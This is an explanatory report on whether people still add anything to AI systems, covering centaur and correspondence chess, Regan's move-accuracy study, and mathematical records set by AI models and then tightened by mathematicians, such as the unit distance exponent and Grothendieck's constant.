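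Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion, described his routine to Nastasio. He plays out the engine's suggested plan for some moves, judges the resulting position, then goes back and has the engine analyse his own ideas, as well as moves that neither he nor the engine had come up with. He sometimes sorts the candidate moves by piece so that he looks at every pawn move and every knight move before choosing. He doesn't always choose the engine's highest-scoring move. A person could also recognise a fortress that the engine scored as a win, and avoid it.

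Much of the work comes before the first move, when Morrow studies an opponent's earlier games to find openings that nobody has properly tested. In 2018 he did this on a computer he had owned since 2008. He thought that simply copying an engine's moves would earn a player a decent rating but not a place at the top.

### Regan's measurements

Tournament results alone don't show whether the freestyle teams played better than engines. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the quality of their moves directly. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse the games, searching each position to a nominal depth of 19 half-moves. If $m_t$ is the move someone played in position $t$, $b_t$ is Stockfish's choice, and $v$ is Stockfish's score for a move from the player's side, then over $n$ positions

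$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\#\{t : m_t = b_t\}}{n}, \qquad \text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(v(b_t) - v(m_t)\bigr).$$

He left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. He also calculated a scaled version of the error, because people and engines make larger raw errors when one side has an advantage.

Each data point was one performance covering at least 100 moves. The PAL/CSS events supplied 850 of them. Regan compared these with 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years, half from computer championships and half from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines. Freestyle teams produced 42 of the 50 highest match rates and 85 of the top 100, when about half would be expected if teams and engines were equally good. On average error, though, the freestyle performances took slightly less than half of the top places, because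 the CEGT engines did so well.

These CEGT engines had two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. The slower pace may explain part of the engines' better showing. The match rate may also mislead, because a team that compares several engines and plays the move they agree on will tend to match another engine too, whether or not that move is best. Average error is less affected by this problem, and the teams had no clear lead on that measure.

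Other biases make the teams look worse. Stockfish ran on a single processor thread and rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, so if a team found a deeper move, the study counted it as an error. Regan argues that a fairly quick analysis can still rank players, much as a net can compare the density of particles in two lakes even if most slip through. His argument holds for ordinary mistakes, but less well for the rare deep ideas a person might contribute.

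Regan's choice of Stockfish removed a problem with his earlier study, which had used Rybka 3 as the judge even though many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. His results are reasonable evidence that, up to 2008, the best teams were at least as accurate as engines alone. They don't establish how much of that accuracy came from the people, especially as freestyle rules also let engines enter with little or no human help.

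### Engines finish first

By November 2013, when Cowen wrote about Regan's data, some players on a computer-chess forum thought that people no longer added anything to an engine at 90 minutes per game, but still helped at a day per move. A person needs time to find and check a line that the engine has underrated. With less time, the person's changes to the engine's choices may be no better than random.

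Freestyle events continued on the Infinity Chess server. Intagrand, a team of four people that included Williams, topped the server's rating list for 2010 to 2014, but the list ranked only centaurs, so it doesn't show that they were still ahead of engines. The clearest sign of a change came in 2017, when an engine called Zor won the server's Ultimate Challenge and the best centaur came third. Kasparov said that same year that a centaur with the right operator would still beat the best computers, and a single tournament doesn't refute him.

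### The disappearance of decisive games

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines in its world championship. A final usually has 17 players, each of whom plays the other 16 at the same time, with 50 days for every ten moves. Before engines were good enough to help, players won many games in these finals. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in 1968 with 12 wins and four draws.

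The table gives the number of decisive games, those with a winner, in recent finals. The numbers for the 24th and 29th come from the ICCF's own results in *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. Those for the 27th come from the standings in *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*. A reader's comment on the player page *Andrey Kochemasov* quotes the total for the 30th from the magazine Chess Mail. The results table for the 32nd is in Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*.

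| Final | Years | Decisive games | Share | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–12 | 35 of 136 | 26% | 3 by default |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 16 of 136 | 12% | |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 13 of 136 | 10% | |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 9 of 136 | 7% | |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 17 of 136 | 13% | 13 were losses by one player |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 0 of 126 | 0% | A forum user's count |

The rise in decisive games in the 32nd final is misleading. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* lists 13 of the 17 as losses by Steffen Bock, who, by Edwards's account, agreed to three draws and then suddenly resigned all his other games. The remaining four include the game that Edwards won through his opponent's clerical error. In notes reproduced in Tomas's *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, Edwards describes a second player overlooking a checkmate in an even position and a third resigning for reasons largely unrelated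 to the position. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) treats only one of the four as an ordinary win, Sergey Osipov's against Thomas Schwetlick.

A user in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* gives the figures for the 33rd final. The ten missing games are probably those that former champion Aleksandr Dronov left unfinished when he died in December 2023. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, noticed nine wins appear in the results that month, and another member explained why. Ten players shared the title. The Lichess user also counted 13 draws and no wins in the early part of the 34th final, and one decisive game in the 2024 candidates' event, the stage before the final. The loser of that game had played a move outside the engine's top five suggestions.

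### Edwards's case for human ideas

Edwards, who won the 32nd final on tie-break, believes people still matter. His best evidence is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that engines had rejected because Black could apparently trap a white knight a few moves later. But White can let the knight go and sacrifice a bishop next to Black's king, which wins by force. The engines confirmed this only when Edwards set up the position after the sacrifice and made them analyse it. He knew what to look for because he had written a book about that sacrifice. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position a month later and played a different move.

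This is a well-documented human win, since the engines had rejected the move and later rated it as good. But it dates from a period that Edwards considers over. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that neural-network engines have since changed everything, and the main hope left for people may be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked. He told Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that engines remain "miserable planners" in such positions.

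Edwards's example from the final is a 119-move game against Osipov, on which he says he spent thousands of hours. He chose an unusual opening that kept most of the pieces on the board. Then he rearranged his pieces for 38 moves, without a capture or a pawn move, until Osipov had to push a particular pawn one square. The engines scored the position at about 0.3 pawns in Edwards's favour throughout and rated all the sensible moves equally. Edwards thinks he could have forced the pawn one square further, but not within the fifty-move limit. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn.

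The Osipov game shows that a person can form a plan an engine doesn't propose, but not that the plan was better than the engine's. Edwards suspects that he missed a win somewhere. Tomas hopes his analysis will hold up, but notes that Stockfish 15 quickly refutes long analyses people made with older engines.

Edwards also says that Russian players did poorly at the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly because sanctions cut them off from powerful computers. If he is right, hardware still made a difference between teams, which does not support the claim that human ideas mattered.

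### Two explanations of the draws

The draws could mean that people add nothing to a modern engine, or that chess from its normal starting position is a draw when both sides play this well, so that even a real human contribution cannot change the result. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, takes the second view, writing that both sides now play so skilfully that technical accidents decide the title more than skill does.

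Such a ceiling certainly exists, because it also hides differences in strength between engines. A contributor to *ELO rating* says that Stockfish's developers can no longer measure its progress in games from balanced openings, and that the order at the top of one rating list based on such games is close to random. New versions still beat old ones when games start from positions that favour one side. If two engines of different strength can draw nearly all their games, so can two centaurs, however much the person on one team contributes.

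The frequency of draws doesn't show that people add anything to their engines' play. The best evidence that they once did comes from before draws became so common. In the 24th final, Marjan Šemrl won six games and lost none against opponents who could all use engines. Dronov won the title three times between 2010 and 2018, which would be unlikely if the finalists had been equally good. Both players' success may be due to their own ideas, or to their computers and the hours they put in.

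More recent evidence suggests the person's contribution to choosing moves is now close to zero, and sometimes negative. Engines finished ahead of centaurs in 2017 in games where wins were still possible, and many of the latest losses in correspondence chess look like human errors. In one qualifying game discussed on Lichess, the loser made a capture that even the weak engine in a web browser immediately rates as bad. One forum member still thinks people are essential in the opening, where the board is full and engines cannot calculate far enough ahead. That is plausible for choosing openings, as Edwards did to keep the Osipov game alive, but no recent wins support it.

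### How to tell them apart

An obvious test, which both sides of the argument have asked for, is to enter an engine with nobody helping it. Edwards calls it a fantasy that anyone could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges those who believe it to prove it. A sceptic on Lichess expects that three minutes of Stockfish per move would draw every game, but doesn't know anyone who would bother to try.

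If the engine drew every game, the test would refute Edwards's claim about laptops but show little else. An engine that lost one game in a hundred would still have about an 85% chance of playing 16 games without a loss. Even with the 126 draws of the 33rd final, the true rate of decisive games could be as high as 2.4% by the usual 95% standard.

Starting from unbalanced positions would be much more informative. The Top Chess Engine Championship already does this, and has its engines play each opening twice, once from each side. If both games are draws, or the favoured side wins both, the engines have done equally well. If one engine wins from the favoured side and draws from the other, it has done better. According to the Lichess thread, the organisers aim for an advantage of about one pawn, at which the favoured side wins about half the time. At 0.8 pawns almost every game is a draw.

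A rough model shows how much this matters. Let $x$ be the favoured side's advantage in pawns after the opening, and suppose that it wins with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-1)/0.07}}.$$

With the constant at 0.07, the favoured side wins about one game in twenty at $x = 0.8$, roughly as the thread describes. If a person's help is worth an extra 0.02 pawns, the chance of winning from a normal position with an advantage of 0.3 rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 17,000, which no tournament could detect. From an advantage of one pawn, it rises from 50% to 57%. In a match between a centaur with this help and the engine alone, the centaur would win about 57% of its games with the favoured side, and the engine would win about 43% of its games with that side. Playing around 190 openings, each from both sides, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

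Both sides would need the same hardware and the same number of days per move, or the match would measure computing power instead of the person's help. Nobody appears to have run such a match at correspondence speed. So far, the federation has looked for ways to separate the players within its existing events. Its 2023 congress considered a new tie-break, and Dronov had proposed giving players less time. Less time would probably produce more wins, but also more of the human slips that already decide most of the few games that aren't drawn.

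## Mathematical bounds: where people improved on AI, and AI on people

A draw in correspondence chess doesn't show which team played better. Much smaller differences can be measured in mathematical problems where the answer is an unknown number and mathematicians prove limits on it, called bounds. Each tighter bound has a date and an author. An AI system that sets such a record has done better than everyone who tried before it, so it counts as strong on that problem. If a person then tightens the bound, that is a human win that others can check.

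### Multiplying matrices

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices (tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and people have looked for similar savings for larger matrices ever since.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search into a single-player game. A three-dimensional table of numbers represents the whole product, each move subtracts one multiplication's contribution, and the player tries to reduce every entry to zero in as few moves as possible. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (October 2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues reported a scheme for 5-by-5 matrices with 96 multiplications, two fewer than the previous record. The scheme works in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1.

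Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a scheme with 95 multiplications. They started from AlphaTensor's scheme and rearranged it, keeping it correct at every step, until one multiplication became unnecessary. They then developed these rearrangements into a general search method. In early 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole used it to reach 93, in a scheme that works for ordinary numbers too.

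DeepMind's next system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. In May 2025 it matched the 93-multiplication scheme but did not beat it. For 4-by-4 matrices it found a scheme with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice, but it required complex numbers. A month later Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication scheme that works without complex numbers.

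### Sums, differences and packings

AlphaEvolve also improved a bound on sets of whole numbers. Adding 3 and 5 gives the same result in either order, but subtracting them gives 2 or −2, so a set usually has more differences than sums. The problem asks how far the differences can outnumber the sums, and measures this by an exponent $\theta$. If $U$ is a finite set of non-negative whole numbers that includes 0, $U+U$ is the set of its sums and $U-U$ the set of its differences, then

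$$\theta \ge 1 + \frac{\log\bigl(|U-U|/|U+U|\bigr)}{\log(2\max U + 1)}.$$

Anyone can therefore break the record by finding a better set. AlphaEvolve raised the bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Eight days after DeepMind's announcement, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.173050, a slightly larger step than AlphaEvolve's. His set has more than $10^{43546}$ members, too many to list, so he had to describe it by a rule and calculate the numbers of sums and differences. In early June, Fan Zheng raised the bound to 1.173077.

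These cases were not typical of AlphaEvolve's results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36. Nobody appears to have counted how many of those 23 records people have since beaten, so the famous reversals don't show how often that happens.

Some of the published records that AlphaEvolve beat were also weaker than what existing software could achieve. *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) wrote several of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems, including packings, as ordinary optimisation problems and gave them to two existing solvers, the commercial FICO Xpress and the free SCIP. The unmodified solvers matched AlphaEvolve's results and in several cases beat them.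 The people's contribution was to write the problems in a form the solvers could use.

*ImprovEvolve* (2026) gives a rare comparison of results before and after human editing. An AI system evolved a program that repeatedly improves a given solution and then disturbs it. For packing equal hexagons into a larger hexagon, the program set records with 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons. After light human editing, it set further records with 14, 17 and 23. In another AlphaEvolve problem, on how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, an edited program raised the bound from 0.96102 to 0.96258, an improvement of less than 0.2%.

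### How many pairs of points can be one unit apart?

The most closely documented case concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place $n$ points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? Points spaced 1 apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$.

Erdős found that a grid has more pairs of points one unit apart if it is scaled so that some longer distance becomes 1. For example, $65 = 1^2+8^2 = 4^2+7^2$, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$. Shrinking the grid by that factor puts each of them one unit away. With the best choice of distance, the number of unit-distance pairs grows like $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for a constant $c$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above some fixed positive number.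 In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the exponent cannot exceed 4/3. No one improved either bound on the exponent for over forty years after that.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The proof gives arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the presentation.

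The construction generalises Erdős's grid. A grid point can be treated as a complex number $a+bi$ with whole-number parts. Some ordinary primes then split into two mirror-image factors; for example, $5=(2+i)(2-i)$. Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a number of squared length $5\times13=65$, and each extra prime doubles the number of choices. But each prime also increases the distance, which requires a larger grid. The small primes that split soon run out.

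The model replaced the grid with richer number systems, called number fields. The degree of a field is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its members. Adding $\sqrt3$ to the system above, for instance, gives numbers of the form $a+bi+c\sqrt3+di\sqrt3$, and the degree is 4. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao gives a rough calculation of why the degree matters. Suppose that one uses $t$ primes of size about $T$ in a field of degree $D$, and that each splits as far as possible, into $D/2$ mirror-image pairs. There are then $2^{Dt/2}$ choices, and the arrangement needs about $n \approx T^{Dt/2}$ points. The number of pairs is therefore about

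$$n\cdot 2^{Dt/2} \approx n^{1+\log 2/\log T}.$$

Erdős kept $D$ fixed, so he had to use more primes to reach larger $n$, which made $T$ grow and the gain in the exponent shrink. The model kept the primes fixed and let $D$ grow, so the gain stays the same however large $n$ becomes.

The calculation leaves out the hard part, which is that factorisation into primes is no longer unique in most of these fields. A quantity called the class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and a large class number can cancel the whole gain. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields, of increasing degree, in which the chosen primes still split and the class number stays small enough to preserve the gain. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences by a method that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964.

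### Why people had missed it

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians check and shorten the proof and add comments, including on why nobody had found the construction earlier. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, thinks it would have taken an unlikely combination. A person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough theory to see that suitable fields exist.

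Will Sawin adds a technical reason. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one other field and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's bound whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields and considered letting their degree grow, but found the idea too unwieldy to pursue.

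Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts could have found a counterexample if they had looked for one for as long as they spent reading the model's proof. She adds that, without the proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble that group. She is judging in hindsight, and Tsimerman warns that people are tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. But her view fits the record, since every major tool had already been published.

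### From 6 × 10⁻³⁸ to 0.014

The model's proof shows that $\delta$ is positive without giving its value. Alon and colleagues calculated $\delta \approx 6.24\times10^{-38}$ for their own simplified proof. Following a suggestion of Sawin's, they replaced the model's many primes, each used once, with the single prime 101 raised to a power of about $7.6\times10^{17}$.

They took almost the smallest power for which the argument works and did not try to get a large number, so the gain they calculated is the tiny amount left over after rounding up. Doubling that power in their formula raises $\delta$ to about $2.5\times10^{-20}$, so $6\times10^{-38}$ is a poor baseline for judging later improvements.

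Sawin (2026) proved in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* that $\delta$ can be 0.014114. OpenAI mentioned 0.014 in its announcement, so the public learned of the disproof and the improvement on the same day. Sawin was one of the nine people who had seen the proof in advance.

Sawin kept the model's strategy and tightened almost every step. The most important change was probably to the choice of primes. The model's construction required each prime to split completely, and the smallest primes that do so are typically very large. The gain in Tao's calculation is $\log 2/\log T$, so large primes make it smaller. Sawin let primes split only partway, which allowed him to use 2, 3, 5 and 7. He also used powers of each prime, because a prime raised to the power $k$ gives $k+1$ choices instead of two. His final construction uses $2^{50}$ and $3^{31}$.

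Other changes reduced the loss from the class number in the proof. Sawin needed only the ratio between the class numbers of two related fields, which is smaller than the class number, and he used a sharper published bound on that ratio. He also chose fields with smaller discriminants. The discriminant is a measure of a field's size that limits its class number. His paper is about as long as OpenAI's original write-up.

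Sawin also calculated that the method's exponent could not exceed $1+1/4.116$, or about 1.243, even if every class number were 1, the smallest possible value. Better parameters alone therefore cannot bring the method up to the upper bound of 4/3. The true limit may be lower than 1.243, because class numbers in suitable fields are likely to be larger than 1.

For $10^{100}$ points, a gain of 0.014 in the exponent multiplies $n$ by $10^{1.4}$, or about 25, while a gain of $6\times10^{-38}$ makes no visible difference. These factors omit a constant in Sawin's theorem, which divides the bound by about $2\times10^{17}$. At that size, Erdős's grid is far better, with more than a trillion unit distances per point. Sawin's arrangements overtake it only when the number of points has roughly $10^{21}$ digits. The arrangements have no practical use, but the result matters because it settles how the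 count grows in the long run.

### The record after Sawin

Sawin's proof turned the problem into a search for good parameters. These are a set of primes $T$ that defines the fields, a set $S$ of primes to split, the power for each prime in $S$, and one other number. Sawin wrote that he had not optimised any of them very carefully.

A day after the announcement, a blogger improved the exponent to 1.03172. As nor explains in *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem*, OpenAI's public model GPT-5.5 Pro found the construction and most of the proof with mild steering. The blogger has no formal training in algebraic number theory. Sawin had used 13 primes in $T$ and 22 in $S$, while the new construction used 81 and 1,264. A larger $T$ helps because the fields exist only if

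$$|T| + |S| + s + 1 \le \frac{(|T|-1)^2}{4},$$

where $s$ is the number of primes in $S$ that split in the first field of the series. The right-hand side grows with the square of $|T|$. With 13 primes it is 36, and with 81 it is 1,600, which leaves much more room for $S$.

Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, kept Sawin's 13 primes and used an evolutionary search to adjust everything else. The search tried about 23,000 combinations in under ten minutes and reached 1.0152. With 67 primes in $T$, the same approach reached 1.031. Most of the improvement therefore came from enlarging $T$, which required no new idea about geometry.

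Other people then changed the proof as well as the parameters. The records below come mainly from the online table *Erdős unit distance exponent*, which also notes where contributors used AI.

| Date, 2026 | Gain in exponent | Contributor | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 0.01411 | Sawin | The original proof |
| 21 May | 0.03172 | nor | GPT-5.5 Pro found the parameters |
| 21 May | 0.03184 | mlewko | GPT-5.5 Pro found the parameters |
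| 22 May | 0.03335 | spiderduckpig | None noted |
| 22 May | 0.03447 | Naslund | GPT-5.5 Pro and human work |
| About 25 May | 0.03583 | Naslund | GPT-5.5 Pro and human work |

In July, Tao still gave 0.03583 as the best known gain, but Emmerich mentions June updates on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow that exceeded 0.036. For $10^{100}$ points, a gain of 0.036 would multiply $n$ by about 4,000 instead of 25, again ignoring constants. That gain is less than a sixth of the 0.243 that Sawin's ceiling allows.

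Sawin's 0.014 is a clear human win over the original model's proof, which gave no figure. It held the record for one day. Most of the people who improved on it worked with an AI system, and the AI did most of the mathematics in the first of these improvements.

Anthropic's model Mythos also helped find a construction between Erdős's and OpenAI's. It lets both the degree and the number of primes grow, and needs less number theory. After some optimisation, Tao obtains a gain of $c/\log\log\log n$, which fades to zero more slowly than Erdős's. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, proves a gain that fades faster than Tao's but still beats Erdős's grid. Tao can easily imagine that someone might have found the Mythos construction first and then refined it into OpenAI's.

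### New problems for the same idea

People also used the model's idea on other problems. In the sum-product conjecture, Erdős and Endre Szemerédi proposed that any set of $n$ numbers has nearly $n^2$ different sums or nearly $n^2$ different products. For example, the numbers from 1 to $n$ have only $2n-1$ sums but many products, while the powers of 2 have few products but many sums.

*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) appeared the same month as OpenAI's proof. Its authors write that the unit distance counterexample inspired them to look again at number fields of large degree. Their construction needed much less number theory than the model's. In September, Solymosi's *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* (2026) combined the two constructions to show that a single set of complex numbers can have few sums, few products and many unit distances.

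In *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), an AI system improved on the author's plan. The problem is to place $n$ points, each with a line through it, so that every point stays as far as possible from the other lines. The author planned to use number fields of high degree to raise the best known distance from about $n^{-0.811}$ to $n^{-4/5}$. GPT-5.6 Pro suggested a different set of numbers to build from, which gave $n^{-2/3}$, the best possible exponent. The author credits this step entirely to the model.

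### Faster algorithms and gaps between primes

In October 2026, people strengthened an AI system's proof about the speed of algorithms. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For decades the best algorithms took about $n^2$ steps for 3SUM and about $n^3$ steps for shortest paths in a network of $n$ points, and computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too.

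Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explains that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The published exponents come from the strengthened version, so they don't show how much of the gain is due to the two people. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 removes less than 2% of the steps, before counting any extra work the new method requires. As with unit distances, the result matters because the exponent moved at all, and later work may well lower it further.

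The order was reversed for a problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but they have proved only that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some larger number. By 2014 they had lowered that number to 246. Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 in August 2026, the first improvement in twelve years, and within days an OpenAI model lowered it to 186. The short delay suggests that her work drew attention to the problem or gave the model something to build on, but the timing alone can't establish either.

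### Why the improvements come so fast

| Problem | AI result | Human improvement | Delay | Later AI result | Did the person use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 matrices, modulo 2 | AlphaTensor: 96 | Kauers and Moosbauer: 95 | Days | AlphaEvolve matched a later human record of 93 | Started from AlphaTensor's scheme |
| Sums and differences | AlphaEvolve: 1.1584 | Gerbicz: 1.173050; Zheng: 1.173077 | 8 days; about 3 weeks | – | None reported |
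| Overlap of a function with its shifts | AlphaEvolve: 0.96102 | *ImprovEvolve*, edited program: 0.96258 | About 3 months | – | Edited an AI-written program |
| Unit distances | OpenAI model: above 1 | Sawin: 1.0141 | Announced together | GPT-5.5 Pro with nor: 1.0317, a day later | Started from the model's proof |
| 3SUM | Anthropic model: below 2 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams: 1.9992 | Published together | – | Started from the model's proof |

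One reason the delays were short is that people can learn from a proof where to look. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, imagines leading an expert to the unit distance proof by a series of hints. The first would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to Gowers when he thought about the problem. Once OpenAI had shown that counterexamples exist, nobody had to risk months of work on an idea that might be hopeless. This explains Gerbicz's result less well, because everyone already thought better sets might exist.

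Slack in the first result explains more of the cases. A proof that only has to show $\delta$ is positive can use very loose estimates at each step, and the 13 primes in Sawin's own construction left others more room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's result on sums and differences had a different kind of slack because its set was tiny compared with one that a person could describe by a rule.

The amount of attention a problem gets also matters. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, points out that the best independent AI mathematics has come from running models through whole lists of problems, which gives each problem more attention than people had given it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) likewise reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August came from Erdős's problems. The announcement of a solution then attracts specialists who had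 never considered the question. Wood, for example, had not heard of the unit distance problem before she saw the solution.

These reasons also apply when the first author is a person. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Other mathematicians lowered that number to 4,680 within months and to 246 within a year. A quick improvement on an AI system's record is therefore weak evidence that people have some ability the system lacks. The evidence would be better if the system, or a similar one, failed to find the improvement when asked for the best possible number. The unit distance record is not such a case, because a public model found most of the improvement still available from adjusting Sawin's parameters within a day.

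## Human insight in AI-assisted proofs

A person working on an AI-assisted proof may choose the approach, supply a missing idea, see something useful in a failed attempt, or notice that a computer has proved the wrong statement. These contributions can't be measured by comparing an old number with a new one, as Sawin's tighter bound on the unit distance exponent can, and the evidence for them comes mostly from the participants' own accounts. The First Proof tests bar human help, so they show what AI systems can do without it.

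### The Merzon–Smirnov conjecture

The University of Virginia's *Mathematicians Outperform AI in Solving a Combinatorics Problem* (2026) credits three mathematicians with settling a ten-year-old question that AI-driven methods had failed to solve. The question is about orderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$. Each ordering has a count, the number of ways to run $n$ pipes through a grid so that they come out in that order and no two cross more than once. Merzon and Smirnov conjectured in 2016 that the highest count always belongs to a layered ordering, which is made by splitting the numbers from 1 to $n$ into consecutive blocks and reversing each block, as in 321 654 87.

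Anderson, Panova and Petrov (2026), in *Computation and sampling for Schubert specializations*, found the first counterexample at $n = 17$. The best layered ordering of 17 numbers has blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 10 numbers: 1, then 3 2, then 7 6 5 4, then 17 down to 8. Swapping the neighbours 4 and 17 raises the count by about 7%. There are about $3.6\times10^{14}$ orderings of 17 numbers, far too many to check, but only 16 are a single swap of neighbours away from this one. The key idea was to look at orderings close to layered ones. The search also required much faster code, because even a single count is hard to calculate at that size.

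The failed automated search was more limited than the university's headline suggests. In May 2025 Adam Zsolt Wagner, working with Anderson and Alejandro Morales, used Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs that look for examples. It found no counterexample up to $n = 16$, and lack of time limited the search beyond that. Anderson had already checked every ordering up to $n = 13$ and found none. Nobody knows whether any exist at 14, 15 or 16, so there may have been none to find in the range FunSearch searched properly.

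The three mathematicians also used AI. Claude Code helped speed up their programs, and after they found their first counterexample, ChatGPT-5.4 Pro helped them find a second, which beats the best layered ordering by 15.6%. They came up with the idea of searching near layered orderings, and it worked. But a fair comparison would give an AI system the faster code and have it work on the $n = 17$ case, which nobody appears to have done.

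### Steering the search for Grothendieck's constant

Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, give a much fuller record of who did what. Their problem starts with a table of numbers $a_{ij}$. Give each row a sign $x_i$ and each column a sign $y_j$, each either $1$ or $-1$, so that the sum of all the products $a_{ij}x_iy_j$ is as large as possible. This is very hard for large tables. A standard shortcut replaces the signs with arrows of length 1 in many dimensions, which makes the problem easy but the answer too large. Grothendieck's constant $K_G$ is the smallest number for which

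$$\max_{u_i,\,v_j}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle \;\le\; K_G\,\max_{x_i,\,y_j=\pm1}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}x_iy_j$$

holds for every table, where $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle$ is the inner product of two arrows. It is the worst possible overshoot.

Mathematicians had known that $K_G$ lies between about 1.6769 and 1.7822. Li and colleagues narrowed this to between $6\pi/11$, about 1.7135, and 1.7818, so the first decimal is 7. They had found the new upper bound earlier, in conversation with GPT-5.5 Pro. The lower bound came from an AI system that they ran from 16 June to 24 July 2026. A reasoning model from OpenAI chose directions and developed arguments, and Claude Code did the computing. Over some 240 sessions, the human operators left about 40 instructions in a file that the system read as it worked. The calls to the reasoning model cost about $5,400.

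The system first looked for a still better upper bound, which requires a better rule for turning arrows back into signs. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six ideas. All six failed because whatever cancelled an unwanted cubic term also weakened the useful linear one. The system recorded each failure and started on a seventh variation.

At that point the operators told it to prove that the obstacle was unavoidable. Naor and Regev had shown in 2014 that rules of this type can get arbitrarily close to $K_G$, so a limit on how good any of them can be is also a lower bound on $K_G$. The system had collected the evidence but had not made this connection. The instruction contained no new mathematics, and the operators' original problem statement had already suggested the route.

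It then proved a limit for two-dimensional rules and got stuck again, spending 14 sessions trying to extend the result to all dimensions. The operators told it to stop refining the two-dimensional case and spend several sessions on theory alone. In session 56 the system found the decisive step. If $b_1$ and $b_3$ are the linear and cubic coefficients that describe a rule, it looked for inequalities of the form

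$$b_3 \ge (1+\lambda)\,b_1 - \left(\lambda + \tfrac56\right),$$

which remain true when one averages several rules. Proving this for a given $\lambda$ yields

$$K_G \ge \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda}{\lambda+\frac56}.$$

The best case, $\lambda = 1/2$, would give about 1.767, but it depends on an unproved inequality. The system tended to attempt the strongest case it could manage. The operators wanted it to first finish any case that beat the old record, and $\lambda = 1$ did so, giving $6\pi/11$. The system worked out nearly all of the proof, and the researchers checked it. The system later produced a bound of about 1.7415 that passed its own tests, but the researchers had not yet checked it.

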